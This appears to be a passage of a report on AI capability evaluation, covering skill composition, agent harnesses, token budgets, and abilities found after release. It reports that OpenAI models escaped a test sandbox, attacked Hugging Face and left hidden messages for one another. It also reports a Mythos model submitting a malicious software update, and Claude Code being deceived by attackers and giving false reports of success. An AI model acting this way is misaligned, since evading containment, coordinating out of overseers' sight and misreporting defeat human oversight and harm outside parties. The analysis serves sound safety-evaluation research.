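Some studies find that training does not make models better at combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each but rarely solved problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the training never rewarded combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the training did reward it, using problems with three to five linked parts, but models improved only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples.

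A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already happen occasionally. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 1,000 and makes eight attempts at each problem, it has a success to learn from on fewer than 1 per cent of problems. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 per cent. When the model first trained on worked examples of composition, it began reinforcement learning at about 40 per cent and reached 50 per cent with half as much training. A failed attempt to teach a model composition may therefore show only that the first problems were too hard.

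It also matters whether such training uncovers an ability or creates one. If the original model could already do the task once in 10,000 attempts, a tester could have found the ability before release by running enough attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial puzzle language in which every step of a solution could be checked. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original rarely solved even with far more attempts. At least in this small setting, running more attempts with the original model would have been a poor guide to what training could produce.

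In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated three sources of difficulty using tasks on data structures, the standard ways programs store information. They trained one version of a small model on single operations, such as inserting 4 into a list, and another on sequences of operations, for which it had to give the final result. Both versions trained for the same number of steps on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on problems up to length 30.

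- **Long chains.** When a task repeated one operation many times, practice on single operations helped only slightly, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.
- **Switching between skills.** When a task mixed insertions with deletions, practice on single operations brought little or no gain. Two other open models showed the same pattern.
- **Joining separate branches.** When a task split into parts whose results the model had to bring together later, the version trained on single operations fell to almost zero, despite near-perfect scores on the operations themselves.

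The version that practised whole sequences did much better on all three and lost little or nothing on single operations. But it also declined sharply on long branching tasks, and it improved only modestly on tasks that required skills it had not practised. Similarly, in a small trial with software tools, practice at making one call to a tool did not prepare the model for requests that needed several. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that the shape of a task matters. Their models learned to solve Countdown puzzles with new structures, but mastered balanced ones first and stayed weak on some lopsided ones.

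He and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain why good scores on single skills guarantee so little. Let ε be the error rate on single steps like those in training. For each situation the model could face, divide the number of times it is expected to come up in the whole task by its share of the training steps. If C is the largest of these ratios, then

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

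If a task has 20 steps and the training matches them perfectly, C is 20, so with an error rate of 1 per cent the chance of failure is at most 20 per cent. But if one situation, such as deleting from a list that earlier steps have rearranged, makes up 10 per cent of the steps in the task and only 1 per cent of the training, it comes up twice in 20 steps. C is then at least 2/0.01 = 200, and the limit becomes 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The model might still do well, but a tester can't tell from its scores on single steps.

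### Harnesses that keep each step familiar

A harness can avoid some of these difficulties because it controls what the model sees at each step. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, start from a weakness of ordinary agents. Most harnesses add every action and result to one growing prompt, so a long task soon confronts the model with a prompt unlike anything in its training. Their alternative, the recursive language model, works as follows:

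1. The harness stores the long material in a programming environment, outside the prompt.
2. The model writes short programs to look at parts of the material.
3. The programs send pieces to fresh calls of the model, each with a narrow question.
4. The programs collect the answers, and the model decides what to do next.

Suppose the task is to count the complaints in 50,000 customer messages. Each call to the model sorts a small batch, which the model does well, and a program adds up the results. Five million messages would need more calls, but each call would look much the same. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe such a task as "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model can handle the input to every call even if the task as a whole is new.

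Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on short versions of six kinds of task and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, they trained it to find two hidden items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, then tested it on finding eight in texts of two to four million. With the recursive harness, results on the long tasks closely followed results on the short ones. The bare model often did better than the harnesses on the short tasks, but it improved much less on the long ones. A tester who used only short tasks could therefore have ranked the systems in the wrong order.

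The gains also carried over to new subjects when the solution method stayed the same. For example, training models to find texts with a similar writing style helped them find similar mathematical problems.

Other harnesses failed on some of these tasks. CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing and running code, did well when a program could solve the whole problem but poorly when every item needed reading and judgement. The coding harness Pi let the model hand work to helper agents, but in training the model learned methods that only suit short material, such as reading a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

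Zhang and colleagues then tried eight harder benchmarks, most of them with very long texts. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-30B and for a newer, stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| System | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| CodeAct-style harness | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, trained on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
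| Recursive harness, trained on tasks made for these benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive harness, fine-tuned on worked examples of such tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 26.9 per cent is a rise from 46.1 to 58.5, or 12.4 points. It compares the recursive harness before and after fine-tuning, so it excludes the harness's earlier gain over the bare model, from 30.5 to 46.1. Much of that earlier gain comes from a single benchmark whose collection of documents is far too large for one prompt. On that benchmark, the model scored zero without the harness and 64.8 with it. On the other seven, the harness raised the average from 34.8 to 43.4.

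The same harness made the weaker model worse, because using it requires some ability to divide up a task and delegate the parts. A harness that is useless with one model may therefore work well with its successor, so a developer cannot rely on an earlier model's test results to conclude that a harness adds nothing.

The fine-tuning also depended on knowing in advance what kind of tasks each benchmark contained. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, received sample tasks from outside the test set, worked out how to divide them up, and built artificial tasks that the same approach would solve. Without this help, training on the original short tasks added only 2.4 points for the stronger model. So the method transfers well between tasks that divide up in the same way, and poorly otherwise.

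Zhang and colleagues measured composition directly by taking 87 tasks that the fine-tuned system solved 97.5 per cent of the time and chaining them in fours, so that each answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, the p^k formula predicts that the system would complete about 90 per cent of the chains. It completed 55.2 per cent, even with two attempts allowed at each task. Hinting that the system should hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the success rate to 47.2 per cent, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5 per cent. The same training did not help the original model, which was much less reliable on the single tasks.

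### The mismanaged geniuses hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) go further in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, arguing that current models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities and are held back by how people use them. In this report's terms, they are claiming a large capability overhang.

In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab tested the hypothesis on LongCoT, a benchmark of long reasoning problems whose parts models can solve separately. The leading models scored below 10 per cent on the full benchmark. Zhang and Khattab used a smaller, easier version with 500 problems and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on it without changing the model itself.

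| System | Total | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in the recursive harness | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |

The harness raised the total but made the results in mathematics and computer science much worse. Zhang and Khattab read the records and found that the model often tried to solve part of a problem by brute force until the program crashed or ran out of time. It also rarely checked the answers its own calls returned. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study the failures overnight and write some tips. The tips explained how the problems were built, worked through an invented example and warned against brute force. With these tips, the total rose to 65.6 per cent.

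Similar tips did not help GPT-5.2 on its own, and generally made it worse. They told the model how to divide up a problem, but it still had to keep track of all the parts in one long line of reasoning.

This is good evidence that the first score badly understated what GPT-5.2 could do, but weaker evidence for the general hypothesis. Claude Code wrote the tips after seeing failures on the benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to new problems. Part of the gain in logic and chess came from running code, which has little to do with combining skills. About a third of the problems remained unsolved. Even if the hypothesis holds for puzzles with known parts, it may not hold for work in which nobody knows what the parts are.

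### What a test of the bare model can still show

If people can use tools outside a model to help it combine skills, the bare model's low score on a whole task is weak evidence of what a later system using the same model can do. In the earlier example of a safety margin, testers allowed 20 percentage points for a year of better scaffolds. On the small LongCoT test, a harness and one night of tip-writing added 27 points. Developers who test with the best harness available at the time, as OpenAI says it does, get a better estimate, but they would still have missed the gain from the tips.

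The bare model's results on the parts are more informative, since a harness cannot make up for a necessary skill that the model, its tools and its user all lack. But testers have to let the model try each part several times, because a harness can retry.

There are two good reasons not to assume that the same methods will work on hazardous tasks. First, someone has to find a way to divide up the task, if one exists. Models did much of that work themselves in these experiments, which weakens the hope that they will keep depending on people to plan. Second, the models had sample problems or records of failures to learn from, while a person planning a serious crime seldom has a few hundred solved examples to study.

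The other reason is that the tasks were harmless and nearly all had answers a computer could check. Checkable answers make reinforcement learning possible and let people improve a harness overnight. Some computer-based harms may offer similar feedback, but it is slower and less reliable for harms that depend on physical work. None of these studies shows that training or a harness would help much with those.

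An experiment could settle much of this by keeping the model fixed while the software around it improved. On release day, researchers would store a copy of the model, write a secret set of harmless tasks, and confirm that the model could do every part of each task. They would then record its best results on the full tasks, both without a harness and in the best harness available at the time. Over the next year, outside teams would build new harnesses, practising only on other tasks, and the researchers would test the stored model in each harness on the secret set. A separate group of teams could fine-tune the model.

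Each task should come in four versions: with an expert's plan for dividing up the work, with a way to check results along the way, with both, and with neither. About 140 tasks in each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 15 per cent. If scores rose only where teams had both the plan and the checks, models' weakness at combining skills would be a real obstacle for novices and for work with slow feedback. If scores rose just as much with neither, developers could no longer treat a bare model's failure at a whole task as evidence of safety.

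## Abilities that were found only after release

People arguing about late discovery often cite the same few examples. To judge an example, it helps to know what the model could do, who noticed and how soon, what the developer had tried before release, and whether the ability was dangerous. It also helps to know which of the three causes described earlier made testers miss it: changed conditions, weak elicitation or an untried combination.

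The list excludes cases where a model failed to refuse a request, such as the bomb-making instructions mentioned earlier, because they show a weak safeguard rather than an ability that testers missed.

### Found by users

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and invited people to join a waiting list for it on 11 June, in a post reproduced by AIhub. By 20 July, a British newspaper was reporting that the model could design websites, according to Mind Matters (2020). The best-known demonstrations came from Sharif Shameem, a web developer who got GPT-3 to write web page code instead of prose. One of his requests was for "a button that looks like a watermelon", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reports in *GPT-3* that Shameem also got a simple to-do list out of it, and that the code often worked or needed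 only minor fixes.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, later described the episode at a conference. Matuschak quotes a press report of the talk in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. According to the report, OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python, but learned from a user's tweet that it could make websites in JavaScript. The report does not name the user, though Shameem fits the description.

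GPT-3 could follow a description in plain English and could write code, but apparently nobody at OpenAI had tried combining these skills to make a web page. Users needed no new tools to do so. The surprise was fairly small, since OpenAI already knew GPT-3 could write Python, and the ability was harmless. Amodei's remark about needing a million users comes from the same talk, but GPT-3 was still in a test with a waiting list when users found this ability.

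In July 2020, GPT-3 users, including players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on the model, also showed publicly that it solved problems better when they made it write out its steps. This step-by-step prompting required no new software. Google researchers named the method and made it popular with a paper in January 2022. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on arithmetic and other reasoning, but its prompts didn't bring out the model's full ability. Gwern lists smaller examples from the same model, including a vocabulary test on which it scored below chance with OpenAI's prompts and above 70 per cent with better ones. Step-by-step prompting improves performance on harmful and harmless problems alike, though it isn't itself a hazardous capability. A discovery of this kind can therefore make many old test results obsolete at once.

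The closest case to this report's running example involves OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025. By the next afternoon, BGR (2025) was describing a craze for asking them where a photograph had been taken. Willison (2025) gave o3 a picture of a road, an anonymous house and some hills near his home in El Granada, California. For nearly seven minutes, o3 cropped and enlarged parts of the picture and examined the number plates, plants and buildings. Its first guess was about 200 miles off and its second was right. Willison then realised that o3 had his approximate location, so he tried photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and it still gave convincing answers.

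Other early tests had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* used a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found that it considerably improved o3's performance. Most of the pictures were old personal photographs that had never been online.

| Picture | o3's answer |
|---|---|
| Featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
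| Bare rocks on a mountain in Nepal | Right to within a few kilometres |
| Student's room in California | Named a university in Ohio as an example |
| Close-up of grass in Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river in Thailand | Ganges, with the correct river as fourth choice |
| House in Michigan | Suburb in Minnesota |

The house is closest to what a stalker would want to find, and o3 got the state wrong. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes another informal contest, in which o3 narrowly beat a strong player of a location-guessing game. o3 had the higher total score but made the better guess in only two of the five rounds.

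More careful studies followed. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) introduces a benchmark for location leaks from selfies and everyday photographs. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 50 private selfies in which o3 was much more accurate than people without special training. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses 525 ordinary pictures from around the world and finds that general features mostly narrow down the region, while a precise location depends on small local clues. A model therefore has to combine the skills of recognizing general features and noticing local clues.

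OpenAI had anticipated this danger in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that reads images. The company reported tests of whether the model could name the city in a photograph. It warned that someone could use this ability to find people who did not want to be found, but judged that the model usually got no further than the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a precise location "via the model alone". By 2025, o3 could also use tools to enlarge images and search the web as it reasoned.

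The section on identifying people in the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests of whether the models would name a person in a photograph or draw unfounded conclusions about them. Neither test covers working out where a photograph was taken. Outside testers also looked for weaknesses in how the models handled images, and one of them may have tried this. If nobody did, the combination went untried even though o3 had its image tools on release day and a few photographs would have revealed the ability.

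The ability endangers some people, but the harm is far smaller than the mass harm that OpenAI's framework covers. Part of it had also been available for months before o3 made it famous. Willison had been impressed by similar results from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, two earlier Anthropic models that lacked o3's zoom.

### Found by building a harness

About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two academic groups described chemistry agents built on it. They connected the model to literature searches, planning software and, in some experiments, laboratory robots, and the agents planned and carried out standard reactions. Combining the model with tools was essential, but one of OpenAI's outside testers had already connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools before release, and OpenAI had described the trial in the model's system card. The agents still often appear in lists of late discoveries.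 GPT-4's underlying chemistry was also not very reliable. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 with vision misidentified chemical structures and gave error-prone answers that limited its use for dangerous work.

In February 2024, almost eleven months after GPT-4's release, a group at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on the model could break into small test websites without human help. The agent exploited 11 of 15 security flaws, but only one when the same software ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had looked at cybersecurity before release and concluded that GPT-4 added little to existing attack tools. The Illinois group used some newer agent software, but a determined tester could have written something similar on release day, so the ability was missed mainly because earlier testing did not draw it out. It was mildly hazardous, since the websites were simple and the flaws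 were of well-known types.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Eight days later XBOW, a firm that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), reported that the model was far better at hacking than OpenAI's tests implied (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 had been about level with o3 on security puzzles and had failed to complete any simulated network attack unaided. XBOW ran GPT-5 in its existing harness, which supplies specialised tools and runs several agents on each target under a coordinator. It compared the results with those of its previous best setup, a mixture of Anthropic and Google models.

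| Measure | Previous setup | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms in one class of flaw | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other setup's findings that it found in one run | 23% | 70% |

The last row implies a larger gain than the doubling in the headline. If both figures describe single runs on the same targets, the flaws found by both agents made up 70 per cent of the old agent's findings and 23 per cent of the new agent's. The new agent would then have found about three times as many flaws (0.70/0.23 ≈ 3). On live targets, where time was short, it broke into nearly twice as many as the old agent did.

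These figures show that GPT-5 outperformed other models inside one harness. They don't measure how much the harness added to GPT-5, because XBOW did not publish the model's results on the same tasks without it. The comparison is still informative, because OpenAI's tests had put GPT-5 level with o3, and de Moor and Ziegler say that o3 had been of little use in their system. They attribute part of the improvement to GPT-5's skill at writing long, correct sequences of commands that explore a target and act on the results. A test that gives little reward for this combination of exploring, planning and programming could easily rank the two models as equals.

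XBOW had an incentive to publish a result that made its platform look indispensable, and by April 2026 it was announcing a partnership with OpenAI (XBOW, 2026). There is little independent confirmation of the result. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) includes a later set of XBOW scores in Epoch AI's index but notes that Epoch AI could not confirm further details with the firm. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its exact size.

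The harness already existed when GPT-5 came out, so pre-release testing missed this ability because elicitation was too weak. OpenAI had allowed for this in general terms, stating in the model's system card that better scaffolding could substantially raise the scores. Finding and exploiting flaws in live systems is a hazardous capability even when the people doing it have permission, as they did here. But de Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, so their result does not show that GPT-5 had crossed the High threshold.

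In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first of these cases in which attackers had built the harness. They were a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and believed was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The model's reports of success were sometimes false.

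This case is partly a failed safeguard, since the attackers misled the model about the purpose of the work. But it also showed that a model with mostly ordinary security software could carry a real espionage campaign through many stages, which is plainly hazardous and requires several skills together. A tester could have assembled something similar, so if Anthropic underestimated the ability before release, the most likely cause is weak elicitation. Showing that Anthropic did underestimate it is harder, because the company was already testing its models for cyber abilities and may have learned from the campaign mainly that somebody was using those abilities.

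### Found before general release

Claude Mythos Preview is often discussed alongside these cases, though its developer found the danger through targeted testing before general release. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first.

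Critics soon asked whether older or smaller models could already do the same. If so, the Mythos announcement had revealed an unnoticed ability in models that anyone could already use. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Their results differed widely on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. Only one model identified the whole problem, and another declared the code secure. Fort works for AISLE, which runs its own system for finding flaws and so competes with Anthropic.

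*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort gave the models short extracts with hints, whereas someone searching a real program first has to find the right piece of code. Fort acknowledges that he did not test whether the models could search a whole program. In a follow-up, he gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, although one model made no mistakes.

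False alarms matter in a large search. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which are seriously flawed. A model that catches all ten but also flags 1 per cent of the sound functions produces about 1,000 false alarms. If it flagged two thirds of the sound functions, it would produce about 67,000, and the ten real flaws would be almost impossible to pick out. Newly repaired code is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary code should be lower than in Fort's trial. But recognising a flaw in an isolated function is only one part of the capability that Anthropic described.

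Fort has stronger evidence from AISLE's full system, which has used a range of models since mid-2025. He credits it with finding more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which much of the internet relies on for encryption. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This suggests that released models, in a harness built by specialists, could already find serious flaws that people had missed for years.

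Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was clearly well ahead of earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its lead in finding them was less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the rise may reflect spending. In curl, a heavily checked program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* similarly notes that the critics' own reports do not rule out an advantage in building exploits.

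A second dispute was about how far Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. No earlier model had completed it. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, called the two comparable and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. One extra success in ten attempts is too small a difference to show which model is better. According to Epoch AI, some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and harder benchmarks later showed the April version well ahead at exploiting flaws.

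The critics are therefore partly right. Older models could already find flaws to some extent, but this was discovered late because few people had built harnesses good enough to elicit the ability. The ability to turn flaws into working attacks was mostly new, and Anthropic found it before general release.

### Found during a test, but outside its scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The models were supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Khaleej Times, names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, both running without their usual safeguards.

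Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* gives a longer history, based on a talk by two OpenAI researchers. The models had been probing the limits of their sandbox since 8 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. They were also leaving messages for one another on a shared server. OpenAI's staff noticed a problem only after the models crashed the server, more than a month later. The staff repaired it without noticing the messages, and within days the models had taken it over again. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and OpenAI took several more days to work out that its models were responsible.

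Much of the surprise was about what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and expected to find some, but nobody had asked the models to attack an outside company. The models also showed how much a group of agents could achieve by sharing what they had learned. Agents that share partial successes can search a task stage by stage, like the experts described earlier, and testing one agent at a time will not measure this advantage.

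This was an unplanned finding before release for the unreleased model. It may count as a late discovery for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use, but because both models took part, it is hard to say what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone. The miss most resembles a failure to test a combination of skills, though unusually the parts of the combination were spread across many copies of a model.

Similar incidents followed elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project, whose owner spotted and rejected it. OpenAI has described two incidents in outside tests of its models. In one, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. In the other, a testing firm had left access open by mistake. Realistic conditions such as internet access help a test reveal what a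 model can do, but they also let the model reach real targets.

### How much the record can show

| Ability | Time after release | How testers missed it | Hazardous? | Had the developer foreseen this kind of ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 making web pages | Within six weeks of the waiting list | Untried combination | No | Partly |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About two months | Weak elicitation | Not in itself | No |
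| o3 locating photographs | One day | Probably an untried combination | Yes, for individuals | Yes |
| GPT-4 chemistry agents | One month | A tester had tried something similar | Possibly | Yes |
| GPT-4 attacking test websites | 11 months | Weak elicitation | Mildly | Yes |
| GPT-5 in XBOW's harness | Eight days | Weak elicitation | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign | Unclear | Probably weak elicitation, if missed at all | Yes | Yes |
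| Mythos Preview exploiting flaws | Before general release | Not missed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face | During testing | Closest to an untried combination | Yes | Partly |

No case in the table is both clearly hazardous and of a kind the developer had never considered. The unforeseen abilities, web pages and step-by-step reasoning, were harmless in themselves. When an ability was dangerous, the developer had usually identified the danger but underestimated how capable the model would be. This supports the view that testers can list the dangers that matter, but it is also a reason to distrust the scores they record, and people can be harmed by a badly measured danger much as they can by an unforeseen one.

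None of the missed abilities clearly depended on tools that appeared only after release. Most needed a better prompt or a harness that somebody could have built before release. Discovery seems to have taken longer when more work remained. Users could try a photograph in a minute, and XBOW already had a harness, but the Illinois group had to build one.

The table omits releases that produced no surprises, so it cannot be used to calculate how often surprises occur. Four rows (o3, the GPT-4 website agent, GPT-5, and Claude in the espionage campaign) describe hazardous abilities that people outside the developer demonstrated after release and that earlier tests may have missed or underestimated. The rate would be one in ten if these came from 40 major releases, but one in a hundred if they came from 400. People also choose which models to examine closely, so even a complete count of releases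 would not show how many had been searched thoroughly.

The selection of cases is biased in both directions. A firm that puts a new model into its harness and sees no improvement has little to announce. De Moor and Ziegler briefly mention several such disappointments at XBOW: early reasoning models made its agent worse, o3 helped little, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5 was the exception even within this firm. In the other direction, a criminal who discovers a useful ability has good reason to keep quiet. The public knows about GTG-1002 because Anthropic could see how people were using its model and chose to publish what it saw, but nobody has a comparable view of how people use a model whose weights anyone can download.

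The skill combinations found after release are fairly ordinary, since some human job or hobby already uses each of them. Web developers turn descriptions into pages, players of location-guessing games work out where they are from the landscape, and penetration testers explore a system and write code to get into it. This is mildly encouraging for people who test models, because they could work through a list of dangerous occupations much faster than 41 billion sets of four skills. But people tend to look for combinations they already know, so these discoveries provide very little evidence about combinations that no human has ever needed.

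## How much ability pre-release tests leave unmeasured

Developers had usually foreseen the dangerous abilities described in the previous section but underestimated them. A released model can have more ability than its tests showed for three reasons. Testers may have stopped it too soon, on a smaller budget than it could have used. They may have lacked a harness that would have let it do better. Or nobody may have set a task that needed a particular combination of skills. Researchers have measured the effects of budgets and harnesses, but for the most part they can only infer how much ability untried combinations would reveal.

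### Converting gains into training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics benchmark may reflect a bigger improvement than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

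1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a better prompt, and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10^23. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests was at least

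(3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20

The fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the original training, but the gain varied widely between tasks. On another set of questions it was about 7. On translation it was 1, meaning no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translator.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-time cost was typically below 1 per cent of the cost of the original training. The highest gain in their summary, over 3,900, came from training GPT-3 to follow instructions. That gain was measured on instruction-following, the skill the training aimed to improve, and the same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

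These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. When Davidson and colleagues looked at somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting. They ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the original researchers may have chosen benchmarks on which their techniques looked good. For some estimates, they assumed that each doubling of training compute adds the same number of points to a benchmark score. In one case, 200 times more training compute added 20 points, so they estimated that an 8-point improvement was equivalent to 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times more compute. By the same assumption, one mathematics technique was equivalent to 1.2 million times more compute, and they acknowledge that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

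### What larger budgets add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models improve when allowed to work for longer. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 million to 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the testing software replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

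The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's budget from its usual level to the level used in the study. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, to roughly compare benchmarks whose budgets grew by very different amounts.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
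| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

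The measured gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the gain amounts to solving one or two more.

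Giving a model more tokens is also only one way to use a budget. On HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the two benchmarks where extra tokens helped least, the models' best answer scored about 14 points higher than their first. The best-answer score counts a model as right if any of its answers is right, so it shows what a user could get if they recognised the right one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

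McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests. The first was a set of 71 puzzles in which a model has to find a hidden code by breaking into a practice system. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The second was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving when they reached it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. Even these unusually high limits were therefore too low to measure the full ability of most of the models in a field where that ability is hazardous.

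A token limit that was high enough for testing one generation of models may be too low for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as they used more tokens. Newer models solved harder problems and succeeded more often on repeated attempts, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens to solve a problem. A developer who keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore tend to miss more of what each new model can do.

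The usual budgets in the table come from published benchmark results. Developers may use larger budgets in pre-release tests, which would leave less ability unmeasured.

### What a better harness adds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that can involve browsing the web and reading files. In ReAct, the simplest harness, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In another, it writes a complete plan before it can use any tools. The third splits the work between a planner, an actor that carries out each part, and a rater that checks progress and can ask for changes. Every model had three attempts at each question in each harness.

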